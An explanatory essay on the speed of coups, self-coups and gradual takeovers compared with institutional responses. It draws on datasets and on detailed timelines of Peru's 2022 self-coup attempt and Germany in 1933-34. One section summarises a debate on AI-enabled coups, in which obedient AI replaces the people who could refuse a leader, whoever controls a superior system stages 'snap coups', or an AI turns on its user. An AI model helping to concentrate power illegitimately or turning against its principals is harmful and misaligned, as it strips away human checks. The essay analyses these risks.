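# How fast power is seized and how fast institutions respond

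## Kinds of power seizure and the bodies that can stop them

A power seizure is a sudden or gradual attempt to hold state power without being checked by parliaments, courts or voters. Whether leaders use military force or legislation, they need time to issue orders, remove or detain opponents, and get enough soldiers and officials to go along. The bodies that could stop them also need time to meet, decide and get the decision carried out. Even a correct decision may not matter if it comes too late. Bermeo (2016) points out in *On Democratic Backsliding* that scholars have written a great deal about why democracies break down but much less about how. The speed of a breakdown is part of how it happens.

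### Coups, self-coups and gradual takeovers

A coup is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other insiders to remove the sitting government, as when officers toppled Mali's elected government in March 2012. The political scientists Powell and Thyne keep a list of coups that goes back to 1950 and includes an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026. They count a coup as successful if the people behind it hold power for at least seven days. The *Coup d'État Project*, run by the Cline Center at the University of Illinois, lists 472 coups that succeeded and 408 that failed between 1945 and early 2026, so slightly more than half of the attempts succeeded. It also lists 281 conspiracies that never reached an attempt.

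In a self-coup, a leader already in office quickly and illegally takes more power, usually by closing or bypassing parliament and the courts, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Such a leader has a head start over a military officer attempting a coup, because the leader already controls the seat of government and commands the police.

Counts of self-coups vary widely. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) found 147 between 1950 and 2022, while *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze 2022), using an earlier version of the Cline Center's data, found 31 over almost the same period. The slight difference in dates cannot explain the gap. Goldsmith reports large discrepancies among the existing datasets and problems with definitions, so the reliability of any success rate for self-coups depends on the list of cases used to calculate it.

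In a gradual takeover, an elected government weakens the checks on its power step by step, mostly through formally valid laws and appointments. The usual example is Hungary after 2010, where Viktor Orbán's two-thirds majority in parliament passed laws that, according to IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict, weakened the judges, the press and civil society in turn. Bermeo calls this process "executive aggrandizement" and defines it by how the changes are made. Each one goes through a vote or comes from an elected official acting by legal decree, so the leader can claim a democratic mandate for it.

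That makes it hard to tell a takeover from ordinary reform. Laebens (2023), in *Beyond Democratic Backsliding*, proposes a test. To count as a takeover, a government must weaken both the other branches' and the voters' control over it at roughly the same time. A government that weakens only one may just be experimenting with its institutions. Laebens found 26 such takeover cases in democracies between 1989 and 2019.

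The categories overlap. Germany in 1933 fits none of them well, since Hitler was already chancellor and kept largely to legal forms, but took months rather than the years a gradual takeover needs. A gradual takeover can also prepare the ground for a self-coup. The dataset *Incumbent takeovers* avoids this problem by counting all expansions of power by sitting leaders, in dictatorships as well as democracies. It lists 495 events between 1918 and 2019, carried out by only 279 leaders, so many of them expanded their power more than once.

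### Who can respond, and what sets the pace

Parliament can repeal a decree, refuse funding, bring down a government or impeach a president. How soon it can act depends on its rules. A quorum rule sets how many members must be present for a vote to count, and a notice rule sets how far ahead they must be told of a sitting. An officer must also have the authority to call the sitting. These rules normally protect members from surprise votes, but in a self-coup the leader can exploit them by using soldiers to keep attendance below the quorum. Impeachment is slower because it requires charges, evidence and a defence. Parliament cannot simply skip those steps to save time, and Pion-Berlin and colleagues treat an unreasonably accelerated removal as one possible mark of a coup by the legislature.

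Courts can annul a measure or order a prisoner's release, but most can act only after somebody brings a case. The government then gets time to answer, and the judges hold a hearing and write their reasons. A court can act faster by issuing an interim order, which freezes a measure until the final judgment.

Soldiers and police can potentially respond fastest. They can arrest the plotters, and sometimes staying in their barracks is enough to stop a seizure. But the chain of command holds them back. When a crowd invaded the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, officials in Washington asked for the National Guard. According to Pion-Berlin and colleagues, they could not get the necessary permissions from the Defense Department or the White House until President Trump agreed to act.

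A civil servant can refuse to sign, pay or certify immediately, without waiting for a quorum, as state election officials did when Trump pressed them to undo the result of the 2020 election. But one refusal rarely stops a government for long, because the leader can appoint someone more willing. How long that takes depends on how well the law protects the official's job and whether a replacement is ready.

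The public can protest in the streets or stop work, and a crowd can gather within hours if people know what is happening and agree that it is an emergency. A tank outside parliament makes the emergency obvious in a way that a new rule for appointing judges does not. Haggard and Kaufman argue in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (2021) that small, incremental abuses divide and disorient the opposition. This may be the main reason resistance to gradual takeovers is so slow, since there is no obvious day on which to start resisting.

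International organisations can suspend a member state, impose sanctions, mediate and, occasionally, send troops. In January 2017 the West African bloc ECOWAS drove Yahya Jammeh from power in the Gambia by threatening force, weeks after he had refused to accept an election defeat. Treaties set which body decides, by what majority, and whether the accused government gets a hearing first. Member governments must also be willing to act.

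Voters can remove a government, but only at elections, which are commonly held every four or five years. By then the leader may have rewritten the election law. Even so, in most of Laebens's 26 cases the leader eventually lost office, through democratic procedures or otherwise, and only a minority ended in the breakdown of democracy. Earlier research had looked mainly at countries with bad outcomes, which made gradual takeovers seem more likely to succeed than they are.

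### Why obedience matters

Most of these bodies issue decisions that others must carry out. Alexander Hamilton, defending the proposed US constitution in *Federalist 78* (1788), wrote that the courts have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", and that they depend on the executive even to make their judgments effective. A court that rules against the executive therefore depends on the losing party to carry out the ruling.

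But a leader's decree also depends on other people to carry it out. An order dissolving parliament has no effect until a soldier locks the building, a clerk stops the members' pay and a broadcaster reads out the announcement. Both sides in a power seizure are therefore competing for the same people, and the outcome depends on whose instructions those people follow.

Pion-Berlin and colleagues tested a version of this on nine self-coup attempts in countries that were at least minimally democratic. Every leader who shut down another branch of government had military support, and all but one of those who failed lacked it. In Ecuador in 2005, congress voted to depose President Lucio Gutiérrez, but he refused to go. The vote took effect when the military withdrew its backing and escorted him out of the palace. The exception, El Salvador in 2020, shows that a court can sometimes stop a president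 who has military support. President Nayib Bukele walked into the legislature with armed soldiers and police to force through a loan, then dropped the threat a few days later when the Supreme Court ruled against it.

Nine cases is a small sample, and the army's choice itself depends on what others do. Generals watch the crowds, the judges and foreign governments before they pick a side, and a quick court ruling or a large protest may sway them. If so, unarmed institutions have a reason to act early, while soldiers and officials are still deciding.

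### Emergency powers

A leader who wants more power quickly does not always have to break the law, because most constitutions allow a state of emergency. This is a temporary situation in which the executive receives exceptional powers to overcome a fundamental threat to the country, according to *Respect for Democracy, Human Rights and the Rule of Law* (Alivizatos, Bílková and colleagues, 2020), a paper by five members of the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law. These emergency powers commonly allow the government to restrict movement and assembly, censor the press, search homes without a warrant and use soldiers inside the country, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024). Some constitutions even let the government delay elections, according to International IDEA's *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*.

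About 90% of constitutions contain emergency provisions, and governments use them often. At least 137 countries declared an emergency at least once between 1985 and 2014, and at least 125 national governments did so in response to COVID. A declaration is therefore weak evidence of a power seizure, which is partly why it can effectively disguise one.

John Locke gave a reason for letting the executive act first in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). A legislature is not always sitting and is "usually too numerous, and so too slow" for what execution requires, and no law can foresee every accident. If a house is burning, someone has to be able to pull down the innocent neighbour's house to stop the fire, without waiting for a statute. But the king also decided when parliament met, so Locke concluded that "there can be no judge on earth" between a ruler who abuses this discretion and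 a legislature that depends on the same ruler to convene it.

The usual remedy is to involve parliament quickly. Alivizatos and colleagues would prefer that parliament declare the emergency itself, or approve the declaration before it takes effect. They would let the executive's declaration take effect at once only in particularly urgent cases, and it would then go immediately to parliament, which could repeal it. Actual constitutions are less strict. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that 81% of constitutions with emergency provisions in 2017 let the head of state declare the emergency, and 56% required some other body to approve it. Just 15% expressly prohibited dissolving the legislature during the emergency, and leaders have used that gap to dissolve the legislature that was supposed to oversee them.

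### The dispute about AI

All of this assumes that a leader needs people, and that people can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could end that dependence. Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, but obedient AI, which reliably does what the person in charge of it wants whatever the law says, could do those jobs instead. A head of state with such systems in the army and the ministries would not need to win anyone over, and strikes would lose their force because AI could do the strikers' work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an extreme case, "snap coups", in which whoever controls a system far more capable than any human could subvert any political or military authority. *AI-Enabled Coups* says that its argument requires AI much more capable than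 the systems of 2025, and that the danger from loyal AI workforces also depends on governments and armies using them.

Others object that institutions would adapt and check a seizure of power. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives reasons for this view, although the organisation ranks the danger among the world's most pressing problems. Those who hold power now, including voters, civil society and the media in democracies, will try very hard to keep it. Regulation may prevent the misuse of large AI workforces. A would-be usurper may also fear that the AI would turn on its user. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

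Developers may also decline to build obedient systems. The law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes the document that the AI company Anthropic uses to shape its model Claude. The document tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Forethought expects pressure against building obedient systems, especially for military use, but worries that a leader who pushes hard enough could overcome it.

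In reply to the objection, 80,000 Hours grants that society may adjust on its own but warns that AI progress could be too fast for it to do so. Today's checks and balances developed in a world that runs on human labour, and if change is fast enough, elections at their present intervals might have little influence on it. On this view, institutions could be capable of adapting and still act too late. The objection therefore depends on legislators, judges and developers getting new safeguards working before obedient AI systems fill the posts that people now hold.

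## How to measure the speed of a seizure and of a response

To judge whether a response came in time, someone has to put the events of a seizure in order and attach times to them. Histories often leave this vague, because their authors care more about why a government fell than about whether the judges ruled on a Tuesday or a Thursday. Five times are enough for most cases:

- The **first public act** is the first step towards the seizure that outsiders could see, such as a broadcast, a decree or tanks on a road.
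- The **first official countermeasure** is the first step against it by anyone in public office, such as a summons to parliament or a commander's refusal to move.
- The **binding decision** is the vote, ruling or order that legally stops the seizure.
- **Compliance** is the moment when soldiers, police or officials actually carry out a countermeasure.
- The **point of no return** is the moment after which they would no longer obey a court, a parliament or an electorate.

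The response time runs from the first public act to compliance. The margin is the time from the first public act to the point of no return, minus the response time, so a positive margin means that the response came in time. If A, C and N are the clock times of the first public act, compliance and the point of no return, then

margin = (N − A) − (C − A) = N − C

The starting date, A, cancels out of the margin. Two historians who disagree by a week about when a seizure began will also disagree by a week about how long the response took, but they will get the same margin. This helps because people often dispute the starting date. Unfortunately, N does not cancel, and it is much harder to observe.

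It also helps to split the response time into noticing, convening, deciding and being obeyed, four stages that follow one another. Noticing lasts until the first official countermeasure. Convening lasts until the responding body can lawfully decide, so measuring it also requires the time at which the session or hearing opens. Deciding ends with the binding decision, and the last stage ends with compliance. Each delay has its own remedy. A parliament that needs three days' notice to meet can change its notice rule, but that would do nothing for a court whose rulings the police ignore.

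### Peru, 7 December 2022

President Pedro Castillo's attempt to close Peru's Congress is a good case to practise on because official records time much of it to the minute. Congress had already planned to debate his removal that day. Removing him required 87 of 130 votes, and according to La Nación's *Autogolpe fallido en Perú*, the opposition's pessimistic forecasts fell short of that.

Castillo went on television at about 11:40, according to an order issued the next day by a judge of Peru's Corte Suprema (Supreme Court), *Requerimiento de Detención Judicial en caso de Flagrancia* (2022). He dissolved Congress, promised elections for a new one that would write a constitution, imposed a curfew and announced a reorganisation of the courts. He said he would rule by decree in the meantime.

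The head of the police, Raúl Alfaro, later said that the interior minister called him after the speech and put Castillo on the line. According to the journalist Ricardo Uceda, Castillo ordered Alfaro to enter Congress, remove the members and arrest the chief prosecutor. Alfaro asked on what grounds, and Castillo said the minister would explain. The minister never called back, and Alfaro and his commanders decided not to obey. The armed forces and police also issued a joint statement, quoted by OnCuba News, refusing to go along with any act against the constitutional order.

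Congress brought its debate forward. Its summary of the day, the Congreso de la República's *Temas tratados en la 25.a sesión del Pleno del Congreso* (2022), gives 12:32 as the start of the session, but the transcript, the Congreso de la República's *25.ª Sesión* (2023), begins at 13:05, with 110 members present and a quorum of 63. The presiding officer offered party spokespeople three minutes each, but nobody accepted. A clerk then called each member's name, and called the absentees a second time. One member voted yes and asked for someone to go and arrest Castillo, who was already getting away. The session broke off at 13:51, after the vote. The summary lists 101 votes for removal, while the transcript lists 102.

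By then Castillo had left the palace to ask for asylum at the Mexican embassy, and his car had got stuck in Lima's traffic, according to Michigan Public (2022). The Corte Suprema's appeal ruling a few days later, *Recurso Apelación N.° 248-2022/Suprema* (2022), puts his arrest at 13:42. Peru's constitutional court, the Tribunal Constitucional, summarises his lawyer's account in *Sentencia 107/2026* (2026). In that account, the broadcast was at 11:48, and both the arrest and the close of voting were at 13:45.

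| Time to record | Peru, 7 December 2022 | Minutes after 11:40 |
|---|---|---|
| First public act | Broadcast, about 11:40 | 0 |
| First official countermeasure | 12:32 at the latest | 52 at most |
| Session opens (extra reading) | 13:05 in the transcript | 85 |
| Binding decision | Removal vote, between 13:45 and 13:51 | 125 to 131 |
| Compliance | Arrest, 13:42 | 122 |
| Point of no return | Never reached | none |

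By these times, the response took about two hours, and the police arrested Castillo a few minutes before Congress had finished removing him. The time Congress spent getting its decision obeyed is therefore negative. The police could arrest him before the vote was over because, as the Supreme Court later held, a high official caught in the act has no immunity from arrest. La Nación, however, puts the vote before the arrest. The order matters because, if the arrest came first, the police cannot have been carrying out the vote, and Alfaro's earlier refusal looks more important than anything Congress did. But the roll-call was already under way, and the police may well have seen that Congress was going to remove him.

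The length of the response also depends on which event ends it. The response took less than two hours if it ended with Alfaro's refusal, but Castillo was then still at large and in office. It took more than four hours if it ended when his vice-president, Dina Boluarte, was sworn in, because Congress did not resume until 15:49. The Associated Press story *Rapid fall from power, arrest for embattled Peru president* (2022), by Briceño and Sherman, gives three hours for the whole sequence, which does not fit the official record.

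The margin was positive, but its size is unknown because Castillo never reached a point of no return. We know only that it would have come after 13:42. If Alfaro had obeyed, police might have cleared the chamber before the members could vote, and a two-hour response could have been too slow.

Peru's institutions also had advantages that others may lack. Castillo's broadcast was live, so they noticed it almost instantly, and a debate was already on the calendar. Congress saved more time by skipping its normal removal procedure. Castillo's lawyer objected that nobody had notified him of the motion or called him to defend himself. The Tribunal Constitucional had already answered this objection in an earlier ruling, which it quoted in 2026. It held that Congress had acted with "legítima celeridad" (legitimate speed) in an emergency, and that the ordinary rules were meant for normal times. It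 added that Castillo had lost his lawful office through the broadcast itself, and that the vote merely declared that loss. On that theory, deciding took no time. It is better to ignore the theory when timing the response, since Castillo could still call the head of the police and give him orders after the broadcast.

Punishment took far longer, with the Supreme Court sentencing Castillo to 11 years, 5 months and 15 days in prison on 27 November 2025, nearly three years after the broadcast, according to Peru Reports' *Peru's Supreme Court sentences former President Pedro Castillo to over 11 years* (2025). The court agreed to hear his appeal in October 2026, according to Gestión's *Admiten a trámite apelación de Pedro Castillo contra condena* (2026), but the hearing was still pending in mid-November, according to Correo's *PJ demora apelación de caso golpe de Estado* (2026). A sentence may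 deter the next president, but it should not count towards the response time, because Castillo had been in custody since the first afternoon.

### What the datasets record

One case is weak evidence of how fast institutions usually respond, so having the same five times for hundreds of cases would be useful. No major dataset seems to include them.

Goldsmith's database of 147 self-coups comes closest in subject. It records who carried out each one, whom they targeted, what methods they used and a "flashpoint date", which shows when the event happened but not how long it lasted. Goldsmith also lists 90 incidents that did not fully meet the criteria, so a slightly looser definition could raise the total by more than half.

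A narrower definition lowers it. Qi (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, counts only leaders who stay beyond their constitutional term by unconstitutional means. Qi finds 83 cases between 1945 and 2023, a longer period than Goldsmith's, and 64 of them (77%) succeeded. Even this definition is not entirely clear-cut, since Qi also uses Alberto Fujimori's closure of Peru's Congress in 1992 as an example.

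*The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced the Colpus dataset, which covers coups since the Second World War. Colpus separates coups that replace only the leader from coups that also change the ruling group. Poverty, a well-known predictor of coups, turned out to predict only the second kind. The distinction probably matters for speed too, because a general who replaces only the president has fewer people to remove.

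The Cline Center records what type of people started each coup and what happened to the deposed leader. The success rate in its data depends on whether conspiracies count as failures. The 472 successes are 54% of the attempts that went ahead, but 41% of all 1,161 events, including conspiracies.

The counts also change from one release to the next. In February 2026 the Cline Center added 67 events, 47 of which it found by going through Colpus. A year earlier it had added 94, including 66 that Powell and Thyne had considered and discarded. It has also reclassified a Brazilian case from December 2022 as a conspiracy rather than an attempted coup. Researchers have to decide how far a plot must go before it becomes an attempt, and reasonable people draw the line in different places. Anyone who quotes a success rate should say which version of the data it came from.

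*Incumbent takeovers* is the exception on duration, since it estimates the year each takeover began, the time to takeover and how long the takeover lasted. Yearly dates are precise enough for Hungary under Orbán, but they are useless for timing an attempt that begins and ends in one afternoon, as are the yearly democracy scores of the research project V-Dem. Timing an attempt in hours requires reconstructing each case from court files, parliamentary records and news reports, as was done for Peru.

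### Choices that change the answer

The starting date is clear when a president announces the seizure on television. It is harder to choose in a gradual takeover, because hindsight makes early steps look more obvious than they were. A fair rule is to start with the first act that an alert official could have recognised at the time as part of a seizure, and to give a second date if historians disagree. Otherwise a precise figure can hide an arbitrary choice of starting date. The "53 days" often quoted for Germany in 1933, for example, depends on counting from Hitler's appointment as chancellor.

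The end of a seizure is harder to date. Powell and Thyne's threshold of seven days in power gives a consistent rule for coups, but it counts plotters who lose power on day eight as successful. It also fits self-coups badly, since the leader already held power before the attempt. A better test is whether officials still obey orders against the leader. A researcher can look for the last such order they carried out and the first they ignored, and place the point of no return between them. This gives a range of dates, which can be wide because judges who expect the police to ignore them may stop issuing orders.

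Some preparation for a seizure may be hidden. The Congreso de la República's *Proyecto de Resolución Legislativa del Congreso que inhabilita por diez años* (2025), a draft resolution to ban Castillo from public office, mentions a series of meetings whose content remains unknown, held in the days before the broadcast, and says that the prime minister arranged the transmission on Castillo's instructions. Researchers should not measure the response time from those meetings, because institutions cannot respond to something they do not know about. But hidden preparation still reduces the margin. If a seizure takes ten days of work and the plotters do nine of them in secret, institutions have one day left once it becomes public. Researchers should therefore record the length of the preparation separately where they can find it out, and treat a short public phase as possible evidence of a long hidden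 one.

### Selection effects

Even perfect records of every known attempt would be biased, because attempts do not happen at random. Plotters presumably prefer to strike where they expect a slow or divided response. If so, the countries in the data will tend to have slower institutions than the average country, and the 54% success rate will overstate the chance of success where institutions are fast. Some plotters misjudge badly, as Castillo did, so this is only a tendency, and its size is unknown.

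Institutions that are strong enough may deter attempts to seize power altogether, but no dataset records people who considered an attempt and decided against it. This makes the absence of attempts hard to interpret. A country that has had none in seventy years may have excellent safeguards, or it may never have had a leader who wanted to test them.

Conspiracies, which an earlier release on the Illinois Data Bank calls "thwarted conspiracies", cause a related problem. When the authorities stop a plot before its first public act, they have responded before the seizure publicly began, so leaving these cases out removes some of the fastest responses. But including them risks counting plots that a government invented to justify arresting its opponents. The Cline Center requires at least two sources for each event, which should filter out some invented plots, but probably also some real ones that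 a secretive government crushed quietly.

The last distortion comes from treating the duration of a failed plot as the time it needed to succeed. Suppose two identical plots each need ten hours to succeed. Soldiers stop one after two hours, and nobody stops the other. A table of durations would show an average of six hours, although neither plot could have succeeded in less than ten. It would also appear to show that quick plots fail and slow ones succeed, when the failed plot was short only because soldiers stopped it. Castillo's two hours likewise measure how fast Peru responded and reveal almost nothing about how long he would have needed.

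Medical researchers routinely record patients who are still alive when a trial ends as having survived *at least* that long. Similarly, a seizure that was stopped after two hours can be recorded as one that would have needed at least two hours. The method assumes that the stopping time is unrelated to how close the plot was to success, which is doubtful if the authorities react hardest to the most advanced plots. Dropping the short cases is worse. Qi found that the way leaders came to power made no significant difference to how long they lasted, but only after excluding tenures under 180 days. That exclusion may be sensible for studying established rulers, but in a study of response times it would omit the leaders who were removed quickly.

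Some statistical models also cover the decision to attempt a seizure. An earlier version of Qi's thesis, *coups and autocoups*, uses a sample-selection model for coups between 1950 and 2019. Such a model estimates the chance of a coup attempt together with the chance that an attempt succeeds, and allows for hidden factors that affect both. It needs some factor that influences whether people try but not whether they succeed. Good candidates are scarce, because plotters who expect to fail have a reason not to try.

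If a country has no recorded attempts to seize power, researchers can still estimate part of its response time from its parliament's rules and past emergency sittings, which show roughly how long parliament takes to convene and decide. These records are much less useful for predicting whether the police would obey. In Peru, that depended on a decision that Alfaro and his commanders made after one phone call.

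## Germany, 1933 to 1934: from chancellor to sole ruler

Adolf Hitler lawfully became chancellor of Germany on 30 January 1933, in a coalition that gave his party only two other ministers. By August 1934 nobody else in office could legally dismiss him. His seizure of power is usually said to have taken 53 days, counting to the Enabling Act of 23 March 1933, which let the cabinet legislate without parliament. No German institution ever stopped him, so there is no response time to measure, only the time each institution had to act, which ranged from four weeks to eighteen months.

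The government's quickest tool was Article 48 of the 1919 constitution, which allowed the president, in an emergency, to take whatever measures public order required, call in the army and suspend civil liberties. Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used it 63 times in 1923 and 1924 but soon gave the powers back, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48*. His successor Paul von Hindenburg, a former general who distrusted democracy, came to use it routinely in place of legislation.

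### Prussia loses its government, July 1932

On 20 July 1932 Hindenburg used Article 48 to remove the government of Prussia, by far the largest German state. Chancellor Franz von Papen had asked for this and took over Prussia himself as commissioner. The dismissed ministers, together with the Social Democrats and the Catholic Centre Party in the Prussian parliament, asked the Staatsgerichtshof, the court for constitutional disputes, for an interim order. The court refused within a week, as the newspaper report *Keine einstweilige Verfügung* ("No interim order") records.

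The Staatsgerichtshof could have granted an interim order. In 1930 it had ruled that it could provisionally settle relations between the two sides if this was necessary to avert serious harm, according to *Erlaß einstweiliger Verfügungen durch den Staatsgerichtshof* (1931). But an interim order could not anticipate the final judgment. That condition is hard to meet when the dispute is about who governs, because almost any useful order gives one side what it hopes to win.

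The main hearing opened on 10 October, the Social Democratic newspaper in Halle reported in *Geht Macht vor Recht?* ("Does might come before right?", 1932). Judgment came on 25 October, 97 days after the removal. The court held that the president could temporarily strip the Prussian government of its powers but could not remove it completely and permanently. The commissioners then carried on as before, according to Weimarer Republik's online chronology *October 1932*, so Prussia got nothing back despite winning part of its case. This meant that whoever ran the national government three months later also ran the largest police force in the country.

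### The first four weeks

Hitler used that police force at once. He made Hermann Göring, one of his two Nazi ministers, acting interior minister of Prussia. Göring dismissed 24 of Prussia's 35 police commissioners, according to *How Hitler Created A Dictatorship in 53 Days* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026), a review of a book by the historian Timothy Ryback. *How Hitler Dismantled a Democracy in 53 Days* (Ryback, 2025), the essay that grew into the book, describes how Göring promised to protect any policeman who shot an opponent, and how he gave police powers to the storm troopers, the party's paramilitaries.

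The starting date of 30 January is probably fair, even though the appointment itself was legal. The other Nazi minister, Wilhelm Frick, said in an interview that day that the government would ask parliament for an enabling law. The party newspaper printed the interview the next morning, so an alert official had notice within a day. *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933* (Morsey, 2010), an edition of documents on the Enabling Act, includes the interview.

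The conservative ministers outnumbered the Nazis in cabinet and could have resisted, but many of them wanted much the same thing. According to the minutes of 31 January, Papen, by now vice-chancellor, said it would be best to settle immediately that the coming election would be the last one. The defence minister, Werner von Blomberg, ruled out using soldiers against strikers because they were trained to see only a foreign enemy as their opponent. His refusal denied Hitler the army's help, but it also suggests that the army would not have helped anyone act against Hitler.

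The Reichstag, Germany's parliament, could demand the repeal of an Article 48 decree. But Hindenburg had dissolved it at the start of February for new elections, and it did not sit again until 21 March.

On his first day as chancellor, Hitler argued against banning the Communist Party because he feared a ban would set off a general strike, like the one that had helped defeat the Kapp Putsch in 1920. Early in February, about 200,000 Social Democrats rallied in Berlin for the republic. But Göring told the cabinet that the Social Democrats would not join a general strike for now. Employers could also have replaced strikers easily, since more than five million Germans had been out of work the previous autumn.

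Göring's police arrested opponents throughout February, and Ryback writes that judges "invariably" ordered their release. He gives no figures, and "invariably" may be too strong. But if he is broadly right, officials were still obeying court orders against the government's wishes four weeks after Hitler took office.

### The fire decree

Shortly before nine in the evening on 27 February, the Reichstag caught fire. Hitler blamed the Communists. The next morning Frick brought a draft decree to the cabinet, and Hindenburg signed it that afternoon. It suspended seven articles of the constitution "until further notice", removing protection for personal liberty, speech, the press, assembly, private letters and telephone calls, the home and property. The police could now hold people without charge, and the courts could no longer free them.

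The Reichstag Fire Decree of 28 February 1933 removed the legal ground on which judges had been releasing people. From that day the courts could no longer free political prisoners, though they stayed open and the police still formally obeyed the law. This makes the point of no return harder to place, because nobody had to ignore a judge.

The decree also let the national government take over the powers of any state that failed to restore order. Papen warned that the southern states, mainly Bavaria, might resist, and suggested consulting them first. According to Ryback, the cabinet added a single word to the draft. After the election of 5 March, Nazis stormed state government offices across the country, and Bavaria's premier fled to Switzerland. The states had their own police and might have resisted with arms, but Prussia, the largest, had lost control of its police the summer before. The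 others knew from Prussia's case that they could expect little quick help from the court.

### The vote on 23 March

On 5 March the Nazis won 43.9% of the vote and 288 of the 647 seats. Their allies, the German Nationalists, won another 53, which gave the government a majority. But the Enabling Act changed the constitution, so two-thirds of the members had to attend and two-thirds of those present had to vote for it.

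According to the cabinet minutes in Morsey, Frick calculated on 15 March that 432 members had to attend, or only 378 if the government left the 81 Communists out of the total, and Göring suggested throwing some Social Democrats out of the chamber if necessary. To prevent a boycott, the government parties changed the Reichstag's rules so that members who stayed away without permission counted as present.

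They did not need the trick, because 94 of the 120 Social Democrats came. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act*, the Nazis had detained the other 26, although Morsey says that some had emigrated. Storm troopers stood in the hall. The law passed by 444 votes to 94. (The total of 441, which many accounts give, was the provisional count.)

Did the arrests decide the result? As Deutscher Bundestag's *Das „Ermächtigungsgesetz“ vom 23. März 1933* points out, the bill would have passed even with the Communists voting. In fact it would have passed with every member in the chamber, since 444 is 12 more than two-thirds of 647. But that assumes the 72 Centre deputies still voted yes. Without them the bill had 372 votes:

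- **With every member present**, it needed 432, so the Centre could have defeated it alone.
- **With the 538 who actually voted**, it needed 359, so it would have passed without the Centre.
- **If the 19 deputies of the Bavarian People's Party had also voted no**, it would have had 353 votes, six too few. Göring could then have rescued it by ejecting nine Social Democrats.

Because of the arrests, the Centre could no longer block the bill alone. It now needed the Bavarians to join it and Göring to show restraint.

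Before the vote on the Enabling Act, the Centre Party's leader, Ludwig Kaas, told his colleagues that if the bill failed, the government would carry out its plans in some other way. Hitler had told him so the day before, and had also promised to respect the churches, the judges and the states, and to let a committee discuss new laws. Heinrich Brüning, a former chancellor from the same party, called the bill the most monstrous thing anyone had ever demanded of a parliament and noted that the promises came without guarantees. The Centre expected written confirmation, which never arrived. The day after the vote, Hitler told his cabinet that the committee would meet only when the government found it useful and would have no influence on decisions.

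The documents also show people treating each other's inaction as a reason for their own. Kaas told his party that Hindenburg had accepted the bill and that the German Nationalists would not help. In cabinet, the German Nationalist leader Alfred Hugenberg had asked whether the president would have a part in making the new laws. Hindenburg's state secretary, Otto Meissner, answered that this was unnecessary and that the president would not ask for it. The finance minister later recalled trying to narrow the bill. Hitler replied that the party leaders had accepted it and the cabinet need not be stricter than they were. Two deputies from small parties that voted for the bill said in 1947 that they had put their hopes in the army.

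The chamber representing the states unanimously approved the law the same evening, and the Supreme Court did not challenge it. Most judges thought the process was legitimate, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum.

### From the Enabling Act to sole rule

Storm troopers occupied the offices of the main trade unions on 2 May 1933. The Centre Party dissolved itself on 5 July, 104 days after voting for the Enabling Act, and a law of 14 July outlawed every party except the Nazis.

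President Hindenburg was the remaining check on Hitler. The Enabling Act left the president's rights untouched and would lapse if another government replaced Hitler's. Hindenburg could therefore have ended both Hitler's chancellorship and the act by dismissing him, as he had dismissed three chancellors in the eight months before January 1933. Hitler acknowledged to Kaas that the president could recall him at any time, but added that he might then appeal to the people.

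Hindenburg never tried to dismiss Hitler. He despised him but had little affection for the republic, and he stood by while Göring purged the civil service (Washington Monthly, 2026). Ryback thinks that hope of a dismissal ended on 21 March 1933, when the two men shook hands in public at a ceremony in Potsdam. When Hindenburg died on 2 August 1934, Hitler merged the presidency with the chancellorship, using a law dated the day before.

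| End point | Date | Days since 30 January 1933 | Who had lost the power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire decree | 28 February 1933 | 29 | Courts, over political prisoners |
| Enabling Act | 23 March 1933 | 52 (53 counting both ends) | Parliament |
| Ban on other parties | 14 July 1933 | 165 | Opposition parties and voters |
| Hindenburg's death | 2 August 1934 | 549 | The president |

The takeover lasted either 52 days or about 18 months, depending on whether it ended when parliament surrendered its powers or when Hitler became sole ruler. Legally, the longer figure is right, because Hitler could still be lawfully removed until Hindenburg died. In practice, the answer depends on whether soldiers and police would have obeyed a dismissal in, for example, the autumn of 1933. Nobody knows, because Hindenburg never tried to dismiss him. The point of no return therefore lies somewhere within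 a range of many months.

The 52-day figure overstates how long parliament had to respond, because it was not in session for most of that time. The new Reichstag opened on 21 March, received the bill the same day and passed it two days later, on 23 March.

### A four-year limit that lasted twelve years

The Enabling Act was due to lapse on 1 April 1937. German parliaments had passed eleven other enabling acts since 1914, mostly in response to war or economic crisis. *Ermächtigungsgesetze von 1914 bis 1933 und die SPD* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2014) quotes the view that the time limit was meant to make Hitler's act look like those earlier ones.

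An expiry rule like this works only if whoever decides on renewal is free to refuse. By 1937 the Reichstag consisted entirely of Nazis, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Adolf Hitler at the Lectern in the Kroll Opera House*. It unanimously extended the act to April 1941, and in 1939 extended it again to 10 May 1943.

The Reichstag did not meet in time to renew the Enabling Act before its third deadline. In March 1943 an official in Hitler's chancellery had listed the options, including letting the act lapse, since only a few lawyers would remember the original legal basis for the government's laws. On the day the act expired, Hitler ordered the government to continue using the act's powers and set no new end date, but reserved the right to have the Reichstag confirm this later. The Allies repealed the act in September 1945. By then, according to figures that Morsey reprints,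 the government had issued 986 laws under it, while the Reichstag had passed seven.

Morsey calls the fire decree the real constitution of the Third Reich. The decree had no expiry date, so the police could still have arrested people without charge if the Enabling Act had lapsed in 1937.

### Chance or long decline?

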